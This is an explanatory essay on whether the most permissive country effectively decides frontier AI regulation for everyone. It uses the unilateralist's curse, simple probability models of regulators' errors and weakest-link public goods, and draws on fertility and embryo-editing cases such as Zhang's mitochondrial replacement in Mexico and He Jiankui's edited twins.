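# Does the most permissive country decide frontier AI regulation for everyone?

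## What does it mean for the most permissive country to decide for everyone?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and people use them almost everywhere, but the laws that apply to them are mostly national. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that companies often build a system in one country and deploy it in others, and that the harm may occur in yet another.

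If one country allows the training or release of a dangerous model, and the effects cross borders, prohibitions elsewhere may achieve very little. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) warns of "a world where the most permissive rules set the floor". A permissive jurisdiction is a country whose law, or failure to enforce its law, allows an AI activity that other countries forbid or restrict. The worry that such a country decides for everyone else is a special case of an older argument about groups.

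### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which any member can take an action that affects all of them, whatever the others think of it. In one example, twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

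The twentieth nation need not be selfish or careless. In the paper's model, every agent wants the common good and honestly estimates the action's value. An agent acts if its estimate, which is the true value plus some error, is greater than zero. Since one agent is enough, the action happens whenever the highest estimate in the group is above zero, even if the average is far below it. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and usually pays too much. In the model, the mistake harms the whole group. Harmful actions happen more often than they should, and they become more likely as more agents are able to take them.

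The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. They also concede that lone dissenters have often done the world good, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that concession.

The same result can arise from a conflict of interests, without good intentions or mistakes. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, treats the same climate technology this way. Each nation has a level of cooling that suits it best, and the technology is so cheap that a medium-sized economy could pay for it alone. Each nation adds particles until it has the cooling it wants, so the outcome is the highest level that any nation prefers, and every nation that wanted less has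 to live with it. Weitzman calls the nation that wants the most cooling the "dominant free driver". The result depends on his stated assumption that the other nations cannot reverse what the driver has done. If they could do so freely, he expects anarchy, with no definite outcome.

Bostrom and colleagues would expect a permissive government to have made an error, while Weitzman's free driver may understand its own interests perfectly well. The countries that said no are in much the same practical position either way.

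### From companies to governments

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the curse to AI companies. It argues that even purely altruistic firms become more likely to take a harmful step as their number increases, if they do not coordinate and have imperfect knowledge. The natural remedy is to take the decision away from the firms. If ten developers in one country each judge whether a model is safe to publish, the most optimistic one settles the matter, but a law can move that judgement to a single authority.

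Bostrom and colleagues recommend this sort of deference to existing laws and customs, but they also recognize that it stops working in the many areas that have no relevant international law. Deference to national laws in those areas, they write, would "merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations", because the nation with the highest opinion of the initiative is the one most likely to allow it.

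The problem changes in two ways when governments replace individual actors. First, a government that permits an activity usually doesn't carry it out, so somebody else has to want to do it and be able to do it there. The aerosol example has no such condition. Second, a government can permit an activity without considering it. A nation that never thinks about sulfate aerosols releases none, but a country that never thinks about AI models has no law against training or publishing them, so it permits both even if nobody there has estimated their value.

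With those changes, the argument has four premises:

1. Several countries are each in a position to permit the activity.
2. Developers can carry it out in a country that permits it.
3. Its effects reach countries that forbade it.
4. Those countries cannot undo the effects or offset them.

If all four are true of some activity, the loosest rule in any of these countries becomes the world's rule for that activity. That rule isn't necessarily a bad one, since the permissive country may have judged the risk correctly and the other governments may be too fearful. But over many such decisions, the curse is a reason to expect harmful activities to get through more often than they would if the countries pooled their judgement.

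The premises also have to be true of the *same* activity, and "AI development" is too loose a description to test them on.

### Training, hosting and publishing

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusts the weights until its outputs improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The term "compute" refers to both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they perform.

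Once the weights exist, anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. A developer may offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on its own or its cloud provider's machines and selling access over the internet, as with ChatGPT. Or it may make an open-weight release, putting the weights online for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

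Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code are all free to use. At one of the hosted levels, customers can adjust the model for their own purposes. The most important step for the question of which government decides is the release of the weights. A developer that keeps the weights can correct a fault for every user at once or turn a customer away, but after it releases them, nobody has to install a better version it publishes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a model's risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after its weights are released, with safeguards that users can remove relatively easily.

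Up to three kinds of country are involved in each of these acts. The home country is the one whose law governs the developer as a company. The host country is the one with the data centre that trains or runs the model. A receiving country is one where people use the model or feel its effects. The United States is often all three, which makes the distinction easy to overlook.

Where a company carries out an activity has mattered in court. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) gives the example of Google Books, for which Google copied whole books and showed short extracts from them online. Google made sure that the scanning took place in the United States, where it could plead fair use, an American exception to copyright. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it happened outside Europe. The United States, as Google's home and host country, therefore decided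 whether Google could copy the books for a service that Europeans also used.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Google engaged in regulatory arbitrage. The term comes from finance, and Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes it as targeting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. In the AI debate it means, more narrowly, placing an activity in a country because the rules there are lighter. Marwala (2026), in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a little further along the coast. Lancieri and colleagues add that the company still hopes to supply customers in the country it has left, which distinguishes arbitrage from giving up a market.

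*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes companies that relocate their business from companies that move only their workloads, meaning the computing jobs themselves. Relocating the business changes a company's home country, whereas moving a workload, which a company can do by renting a data centre abroad, changes only the host country. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU, so a developer may have an incentive to train elsewhere and then sell in Europe.

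Warnings about this predate most of the rules. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that because private AI companies can generally relocate easily, national regulation might lead countries to compete with one another instead of making development more responsible. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) supported regulation but listed companies moving to less onerous jurisdictions as one way it could backfire. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which is sceptical of the case against regulation, reports that OpenAI has also warned that arbitrage will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. Safety advocates use this concern to argue for common rules, but companies can also use it to argue for fewer rules.

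The four premises do not require anybody to move. If the permissive country has capable developers of its own, the second premise is true from the start. Arbitrage matters when the developers are in strict countries and what they want to do is allowed only abroad.

The *International AI Safety Report* defines regulatory arbitrage as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. Bengio and colleagues place it among several problems that are harder to handle without strong international coordination. The others are harms that cross borders, differences in governments' capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards. They also describe the drawbacks of coordination. It constrains sovereignty and leaves less room for countries to try different rules and learn from the results. Negotiations can take a long time when governments want different things, and a common rule may be a poor fit for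 some countries' economies and institutions. They leave open whether countries need to coordinate, and on which problems.

### One model and three countries

How far the most permissive country decides for everyone depends on whether the act in question is training, hosting or publishing a model, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a model called Heron is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in hospital software. Its developer has its legal seat in Arden, and the data centre is in Belmora. Castria has no frontier developers or large data centres, but it has hospitals and many people who want to use Heron. Arden and Castria forbid training, hosting and publishing such models, while Belmora allows all three.

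For training, only Arden and Belmora can give useful permission, because Castria has nowhere to train Heron. Whether the developer can use Belmora's permission depends on how Arden wrote its ban. If the ban covers only what happens in Arden, the developer can rent the Belmoran data centre and continue. If it binds Arden's companies wherever they work, the developer must also move its legal seat, or leave the training to a Belmoran firm. If the developer finds a way, the training run produces a file on a disk in Belmora, which by itself leaves the hospitals in Castria no worse off. The third premise is therefore false until somebody uses the model, steals the file or loses control of it.

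Now suppose the developer offers Heron as a hosted service from Belmora. Castria can order the developer to refuse Castrian customers, and it may well comply to keep its other business there. Something similar happened in early 2026, after an outcry over sexualised fake images of people produced by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security, xAI stopped Grok from making these images in the jurisdictions where they were illegal. A receiving country can get this kind of local restriction without the host country's help.

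Castria has less control if the user is in another country. A criminal in Belmora can use Heron to attack a Castrian hospital without being a Castrian customer. The effects have reached Castria, so the third premise is true, but whether the fourth is true depends on what people outside Castria do. The developer could close the criminal's account or withdraw Heron altogether. Belmora could order it to do so, as could Arden if the company is still based there. Castria can ask them to act, and it can fix its hospitals' software.

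Finally, the developer publishes the weights from Belmora with a single upload. People in Arden and Castria download the file, and those with enough compute run Heron on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. Castria can punish downloading and persuade the big websites to take the file down, which will put off casual users. But it cannot collect the copies people already have, and they would remain even if Belmora repealed its law. Castria can then only try to find and fix the flaws in its hospitals before somebody else finds them with Heron. If it does this quickly enough, the fourth premise fails even here. Otherwise, all four premises hold, and Belmora has decided for both Castria and Arden.

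## How fast does the chance that some country says yes grow with the number of countries?

Heron's developer needs only one country like Belmora, and it is more likely to find one if there are more countries. Suppose each of n countries permits an activity with probability p, independently of the others. Each country refuses with probability 1 − p, so all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one permits the activity is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

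If p is 0.1, each government is 90% likely to refuse. With two countries, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With five it is 0.41, and with ten it is 0.65, so even if all ten governments are this cautious, the activity will probably be legal somewhere.

### Where the probability comes from

The value of 0.1 was arbitrary, but p can be derived from honest error using the model that Bostrom and colleagues apply to individual agents. Suppose the true value of permitting the activity is −1, meaning that it would leave the world worse off. Each regulator's error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A regulator permits the activity if its estimate of the value is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. The probability of this, p, is about 0.16 (0.1587 to four decimal places).

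One regulator therefore makes the mistake about one time in six. The probability that at least one regulator makes it is 1 − 0.8413^5 = 0.58 with five regulators and 0.82 with ten.

The regulators' errors in this calculation average zero, but the highest of ten errors is about 1.54 on average, so the most optimistic of ten governments typically estimates a benefit of about 0.5 from something that does harm of 1. As the number of governments grows, the highest estimate moves further from the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call this the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a group's average estimate tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows. In an earlier version of the same paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance of a mistaken yes climbs towards 1 as agents are added, unless errors have an upper limit too small to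 turn the estimate positive.

The chance that at least one country says yes depends heavily on how bad the activity is compared with the uncertainty about it. If the activity's true value is −2, a single regulator wrongly approves it with probability 0.023, and at least one of ten does with probability 0.21. At −3, the probability for ten regulators falls to about 0.01. All ten governments will therefore nearly always refuse a plainly disastrous activity, and the curse is strongest where the harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it. Frontier AI may well be such a case, because experts are so divided. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

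### When regulators make the same mistakes

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption here. Regulators in different countries may read the same test results from the developer and consult many of the same experts, so if those sources are wrong, the regulators will make the same mistakes.

To see the effect, let each regulator's error have a shared part and a private part of equal variance, which gives any two regulators a correlation of 0.5. Each part is a standard normal number multiplied by √0.5, so that the total still has a standard deviation of 1. Once the shared number is fixed, the remaining errors are independent and the old formula applies:

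- If the shared number is 0, each regulator errs with probability 0.079, and at least one of ten does with probability 0.56.
- If it is +1, everybody leans towards permission. Each errs with probability 0.34, and at least one of ten with probability 0.98.
- If it is −1, everybody leans towards refusal. Each errs with probability 0.008, and at least one of ten with probability 0.08.

Averaged over the possible values of the shared number, weighted by how likely they are, the chance that at least one of ten countries says yes is 0.54, compared with 0.82 if their errors were independent. Ten regulators with half-shared errors are therefore about as risky as four or five independent ones. If they share their errors completely, the chance stays at 0.16 however many regulators there are, but whenever one of the ten permits the activity, they all do.

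Drug approvals give a rough idea of how often careful regulators agree, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) review many of the same drugs. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) cites an analysis of 107 applications in which the two agencies' decisions agreed in 91% to 98% of cases. The paper's own count seems to show less agreement, with 185 new drugs approved only by the FDA and 42 only by the EMA between 2013 and 2023.

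However, a drug often lacks approval in a country because the company never applied there. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, examined 814 FDA approvals of treatments for rare diseases and found that 271 had no European authorisation. The EMA had refused only nine of those. Ding and colleagues conclude that in most of the other cases the company had never applied.

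High agreement doesn't prove that the agencies share their errors, either. Two agencies that each independently approved 90% of applications would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The agencies do have joint expert groups on subjects such as biostatistics and cancer drugs, and EMA suggests that these may contribute to the alignment, although the groups don't make joint decisions. AI regulators have no evidence as standardised as clinical trials, so their errors may be less correlated than those of drug regulators, but nobody has measured this.

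Regulators can also share a bias. If all ten lean towards caution by one standard deviation, they estimate the value of the activity as −2 on average when its true value is −1, and the chance that at least one permits it is again 0.21. That is still higher than the 0.16 chance that a single unbiased regulator permits it.

### Asking each country to be more careful

Bostrom and colleagues borrow one remedy from auctions, where sensible bidders guard against the winner's curse by bidding less than their own estimates. A government could reason the same way. Its permission changes the outcome only if every other country has refused, so it should ask what it would believe about the activity if it knew that all the others had refused.

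In practice this means requiring an estimate well above zero. For five countries to have the same error rate as one, each must refuse the harmful activity with probability 0.966, the fifth root of 0.8413. In a normal distribution, 96.6% of errors are below about 1.83. Since the true value is −1, an error of 1.83 produces an estimate of 0.83, so each country must set its bar at 0.83. A good activity is still very likely to be permitted under this higher bar. If the true value is +1, each country's estimate clears 0.83 with probability 0.57, and at least one of the five permits the activity with probability 0.99.

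Bostrom and colleagues calculate a somewhat different threshold, the one that gives the best expected result when nobody knows in advance whether the activity is good or bad. It rises from 0.54 for two agents to 1 for four. They doubt that people could apply the method exactly, because they would have to estimate how many others could act, and real decisions seldom reduce to one number.

If four of the five countries adopt the bar of 0.83 and the fifth keeps its bar at zero, the chance of a mistaken yes is 0.27. That is much lower than 0.58, but more than half of the remaining risk comes from the fifth country.

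### The weakest link

So far we have assumed that each country either permits the activity or refuses it, but real rules can be more or less strict. Economists have a model for this too, based on public goods. A public good benefits everybody, whether or not they helped to pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. Economists usually assume that the total supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a 1983 paper, deals with the extreme case in which the total equals the smallest contribution, or X = min xᵢ, where X is the total supply and xᵢ is the contribution of member i.

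A sea wall built in sections by neighbouring landowners works like this, since the water comes in at the lowest section. Suppose one owner thinks a two-metre wall is worth the cost and the other would pay for three metres. The second owner gains nothing by building higher than the first, so both stop at two metres. In Hirshleifer's diagram, too, the party willing to contribute least determines the result, although the efficient level generally lies between the two parties' preferences. The owner who wants the higher wall may therefore benefit from paying for part of the other's section.

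Regulation takes this form if the four premises hold, because everybody then gets only the protection that the loosest rule offers. Hirshleifer also allows for intermediate cases by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. The good is purely weakest-link if only the smallest contribution has any weight, and an ordinary sum if all have equal weight. A hosted model falls between the two, since Castria's order to turn away Castrian customers does some good even while Belmora allows everything. Castria's own rules add much less if the model's weights are published.

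Rules that one country can spoil can need different remedies. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces a classification by the economist Scott Barrett. Its weakest-link goods include eradicating disease, securing nuclear materials and preventing "vessel reflagging", where shipowners register their ships in another country. Barrett classes bans on nuclear tests and on biotechnology research separately, as "mutual restraint", because countries supply these goods by not doing something. A country that cannot guard its nuclear materials may need money or technical help. Restraint needs no such financing in Barrett's scheme, but it is hard to enforce.

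A ban on training or releasing a model mostly requires restraint, which affects how well the standard account of free-riding fits. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that countries and companies may invest too little in safety because they can benefit from what others spend. This argument is persuasive for safety research, whose findings people can use without paying for them, but less so for a weakest-link ban. A country that permits a dangerous model is not protected by its neighbours' bans, because its own permission exposes it to the danger.

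The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) support this reasoning. Free-riding was lowest when the smallest contribution set the total and highest when the largest one did. But once one country has permitted the activity, every other country's ban loses it business and protects nobody, which gives it a reason to loosen its own rules.

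### When every country must agree

Requiring everyone's consent would stop the most permissive country from deciding for all, but the strictest one would decide instead. If an activity has a true value of +1, each regulator wrongly judges it harmful with probability 0.16. When five must all agree, the probability that at least one blocks it is 0.58, and with ten it is 0.82.

*Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) compares the two arrangements inside organisations. If a single reviewer accepts a project with probability p, two reviewers accept it with probability p(2 − p) when either can approve it alone, and with probability p² when both must approve it. With the error rates used here, a harmful project gets through 29% of the time if one approval is enough and 3% of the time if both are needed. For a good project, the corresponding figures are 97% and 71%.

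The chance that a project goes ahead differs between the two arrangements by 2p(1 − p), and this difference is the same for good and bad projects when the error rates are symmetrical, as they are here. Requiring both approvals is therefore better exactly when the expected losses from bad projects outweigh the expected gains from good ones. If an activity could end in catastrophe, even a small share of bad projects might be enough to make requiring both approvals better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* favours unilateral action in general because it takes the good projects to have been more important historically.

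There are rules between these extremes. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) studies how committees trade one kind of error against the other. For five countries with independent errors, the results are as follows:

| Who must permit the activity | Harmful activity (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial activity (+1) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides alone | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Any one of five | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
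| At least three of five | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| All five | 0.0001 | 0.58 |

A majority vote does well on both counts, and in Bostrom and colleagues' model it comes close to the best achievable result. It would do less well if the five countries tended to make the same errors. It also requires the outvoted countries to comply with the result.

### What the model leaves out

The calculations assume that governments want the same thing and differ only in their estimates. Suppose instead that one of the five countries would gain from the activity, which has a true value of +1 to that country and −1 to the world. If that country considers only its own interest, it permits the activity with probability 0.84, and the chance that at least one of the five permits it rises from 0.58 to 0.92. Sharing evidence helps correct honest mistakes, but it would only make this country more certain of its choice.

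Governments' decisions also depend on what they expect other governments to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the choice to develop artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a "trust dilemma" between the United States and China. Each would rather hold back if it believes the other will, but races if it expects the other to race. Their decisions therefore tend to match. If two states always make the same choice and race half the time, the chance that at least one races is 0.5, compared with 0.75 if each decided independently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a case in which the leading state pauses even though it would probably win, because it fears catastrophe more than defeat.

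Beliefs about a rival can be mistaken too. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Finally, countries differ in what they can do. Blomquist and colleagues point to a stark disparity between the nations that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use what others have built, so n counts only the capable countries and may be small. Even where the activity is permitted, it takes place only if a developer goes ahead. If each of ten countries errs with probability 0.16, but each independently has only a 50% chance of having a developer both willing and able to go ahead, the chance that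 the activity takes place falls from 0.82 to 0.56. Missing laws raise the chance that some country permits the activity. A capable country that has never legislated on it permits it with probability 1, so the formula gives 1 however carefully the other nine governments decide.

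## What happened when medical procedures banned in one country were allowed in another?

A country that has never legislated on an activity permits it by default. Mexico seemed to be an example in September 2016, when news broke of the first birth after mitochondrial replacement, a fertility treatment that combines genetic material from three people. John Zhang, who headed a New York fertility clinic, had completed the treatment at his branch in Guadalajara. He said his team had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there.

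Fertility medicine is a good test of the first two premises, that several countries could permit an activity and that somebody could carry it out there. Governments disagree about it, a large city can supply most of what a clinic needs, and patients are willing to travel. A presentation published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, uses the term "circumvention" for medical tourism that gets around a law at home. The third premise, that the effects reach countries that banned the activity, is less secure here because a treatment mostly affects the people who choose it and their children.

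### One embryo and two countries

Mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy, have 37 genes of their own. Children inherit these genes only from their mothers, and faults in them can cause severe disease. In the version of the treatment Zhang used, doctors move the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria but no chromosomes left, then fertilise that egg. A girl conceived this way would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change can be heritable.

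The parents were a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh's syndrome, a mitochondrial disease. Zhang's team treated five eggs and got one embryo with the normal number of chromosomes, and the boy was born on 6 April 2016. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, attribute the choice of Mexico to obstacles in the United States. One was a clause, or rider, that Congress attaches to its yearly spending law. It forbids the FDA to spend money on even acknowledging an application for a trial that involves deliberately creating or modifying a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. Since such a trial cannot lawfully begin without the FDA's involvement, the clause effectively bans it.

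The dates do not quite fit this explanation. The rider took effect in December 2015, and a boy born the following April must have been an embryo months before it did. The FDA's ordinary rules on experimental treatments and its earlier action against a similar technique are more likely reasons for the first trip. The rider mattered later, when Zhang asked the FDA in April 2016 for a meeting about a clinical trial and the agency refused because of it.

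Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano noted in a correction that Zhang's team had disclosed working on the eggs in New York, then freezing the embryo and shipping it to Mexico. Earlier reports had placed the whole procedure in Guadalajara. Gizmodo's *The FDA is cracking down on the doctor* describes this as a legal workaround, because American rules prevented the pregnancy and Mexican rules hindered making the embryo.

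Probably neither country permitted even its own share of the work. The FDA (2017) told Zhang in a letter that the modified embryo counted as a drug and that he had not met the conditions for exporting it. According to Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, Mexican federal regulations allow research on assisted fertilisation only to solve sterility that has no other solution, and this mother was able to conceive. Their view may be weaker because they reached it before they knew about the work in New York. Still, Mexico had rules that applied, though it had no rule that named the technique and no federal authority that oversaw fertility clinics or collected information about what they did.

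The penalties were small too. The largest fine that Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano identify was about $62,000, while Zhang's clinic, according to BioEdge, was offering to take women to Guadalajara for roughly $80,000.

The FDA had some power over Zhang because he worked in New York and had made the embryo there. In April 2016 he had promised not to use the technique in the United States again to support foreign procedures until the agency authorised a trial. By August 2017 his businesses were advertising it for mitochondrial disease and age-related infertility. The FDA wrote to ask how he would correct the violation and prevent another, but named no penalty. If he had carried out every step in Mexico, he would have had no embryo to export, and the agency would have lost part of its case.

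In Mexico the affair helped politicians who wanted tighter laws. Congress was already discussing restrictive changes to the health law, and supporters of the changes now argued that an imperfect law was better than leaving room for more experiments like Zhang's. One proposed article would have banned creating genetically modified embryos and transporting embryos, eggs and sperm out of the country. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, who consider the treatment ethically permissible in principle, thought the changes were badly conceived. The changes were still only proposals in 2017.

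### Was Britain right to permit it?

The United Kingdom had meanwhile deliberately permitted mitochondrial replacement. After a long public consultation, Parliament approved regulations that took effect in October 2015. A clinic needs a licence, and the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), decides on each patient individually. It approves treatment only for people who are at very high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease and have no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child. Scientific American reports that only one clinic, in Newcastle, has a licence.

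The HFEA had approved 35 patients for the treatment by July 2025, when the Newcastle team published its results. *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 women had begun or completed the treatment and that eight children had been born, all healthy at birth. None shows signs of mitochondrial disease, according to Newcastle Hospitals' *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment*, although the National Health Service's Genomics Education Programme says that three have had health issues. Eight children are too few and too young to reveal rare or late harms, but they are a much better basis for judging the treatment than the one boy whose birth Zhang announced.

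The permissive country may well have been right, and requiring every government to agree would have prevented anyone from finding out. The United States refused without judging the evidence. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded that mitochondrial replacement was ethically acceptable in principle, within limits, but the rider prevented the FDA from considering any application. In 2019, a House subcommittee dropped the rider and the full committee put it back. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that the Democrat Nita Lowey accepted it but objected that it amounted to "a blanket denial" without regard to "the merit of the individual case". U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5371*, which funds the FDA for fiscal year 2026, contains the same wording.

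The unilateralist's curse applies less strongly when most governments have never studied an activity, or have forbidden their regulator to study it, because their refusals are then weak evidence that the one permissive government is mistaken.

Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022 (Davis, 2025, *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation*), three years before Newcastle published its results, so it copied Britain's law without waiting to see whether the treatment worked. The United States has kept its ban for more than a decade. Britain, the most permissive country, decided for its own patients. Its permission did not oblige American clinics to offer the treatment, and it exposed hardly anyone in America to a risk.

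### He Jiankui and the tightening of Chinese law

Changing an embryo's main genome is more controversial, because the resulting child carries the edits in nearly every cell and can pass them on to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make the girls resistant to HIV.

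China already prohibited He Jiankui's experiment when he carried it out. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* quotes a Chinese guideline that forbade manipulating the genomes of human embryos for reproduction. Provincial investigators, whose findings appear in *Making sense of it all*, concluded that He had deliberately evaded supervision and forged ethical review papers to recruit eight couples. China was permissive only in the second sense of the term, because it failed to enforce its own rule.

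In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. China had no offence designed for the case. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan and gave two colleagues lighter sentences, according to *Human genome editing*. Similar conduct could have led to up to ten years in prison in Britain and twenty in France.

After He Jiankui's experiment, China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* dates this change to the criminal code to December 2020 and gives the penalty as up to seven years in prison in serious cases. The new civil code, adopted a few months earlier, also requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. In 2024 the science ministry issued a guideline that bans clinical research on heritable editing, according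 to Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024). *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that such rules were often in low-level administrative regulations before the experiment, and that the scandal helped move them into statutes. The United States still relies on a clause that Congress has to renew every year.

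The new laws came too late for the twins, and a third child was probably born in 2019. Any of the three could pass the edits on to their children. But three people add very little to the human gene pool, so other countries have barely been affected. A slow reaction was good enough in this case because the later laws can still prevent nearly all the harm that the practice might do.

### Looking for a country that allows embryo editing

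In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a scientist in Russia, told the journal *Nature* that he meant to follow He Jiankui and transfer embryos with an edited CCR5 gene to patients. A month later, Rebrikov had turned to inherited deafness and was in contact with at least one couple. Nobody has since reported a birth from this work.

From 2025, the interest came from start-ups. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that a Californian company, Bootstrap Bio, was raising money to edit embryos. The version republished by Jewish World Review mentions a plan to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Long told KQED that a second company, Preventive, has been exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. AllSides' *Gene edited humans are official reality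 malpractice or miracle* reproduces a reply from Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington, who said that the company does only laboratory research and has no involvement with patients.

Private laboratories in the United States can legally edit embryos, so a US company can do its research at home and would need another country only for the pregnancy. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, suggested that edited embryos could be implanted abroad. He thought that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in one to two years. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports his talk and contrasts his timeline with an estimate by three scientific societies that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. This fits the unilateralist's curse, because the estimate of an optimist like Berry would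 decide whether the procedure goes ahead.

A company that dislikes a country's rules can stay and try to loosen them instead of moving abroad. Cathy Tie, who co-founded the embryo-editing company Manhattan Genomics, started a successor called Origin Genomics in March 2026 and announced that it would operate only in the United States. She hopes to change the law there, or to use state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, calls this an end-run around federal prohibitions. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that her company was still testing its technology on cells in New York City in September 2026.

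Nobody has gone ahead in a permissive country in the eight years since the twins were born, partly for technical reasons. Editing may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so they cannot be sure that the rest are sound. Demand for the medical use is also small, because most couples at risk can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis cited by Undark estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass a disorder to every embryo. Berry therefore argued that the real market was enhancement, such as making children taller or more intelligent, although experts doubt that editing could do much for a trait as complex as intelligence.

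Professional norms have probably also helped. The organisers of the third international summit on human genome editing, held in London in 2023, stated that nobody had established the safety or effectiveness of heritable editing, and most scientific bodies agree. Such statements have no legal force, and general disapproval did not stop He Jiankui. But a clinic in a permissive country still needs embryologists, doctors and tools, and many of the people it might hire or buy from care about their reputation at home. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses two of the more precise editing methods on the condition that they are not used for heritable modification. Such a licence can restrain a company in any country, provided the company needs one.

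These restraints are weaker against founders who have their own investors and don't depend on academic approval. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, says the American rider has "held a line" while people discuss whether the prohibition should be permanent. He also thinks scientists are less interested in that discussion than they used to be.

### Why cloning found no haven

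Reproductive cloning means creating a child with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child anywhere, even though cloning seems well suited to regulatory arbitrage, because one willing country would be enough and customers could travel there.

The law is one reason clinics don't offer human cloning, even in places known for leniency. Mexico City punishes creating human beings by cloning with two to six years in prison, although Zhang believed Mexico had no rules at all. China's 2020 offence covers cloned embryos as well as edited ones. Cloning also has few customers, because people who cannot conceive can use donated eggs, sperm or embryos to have a child without a dangerous experiment. A doctor who offered cloning would risk a career for a handful of patients.

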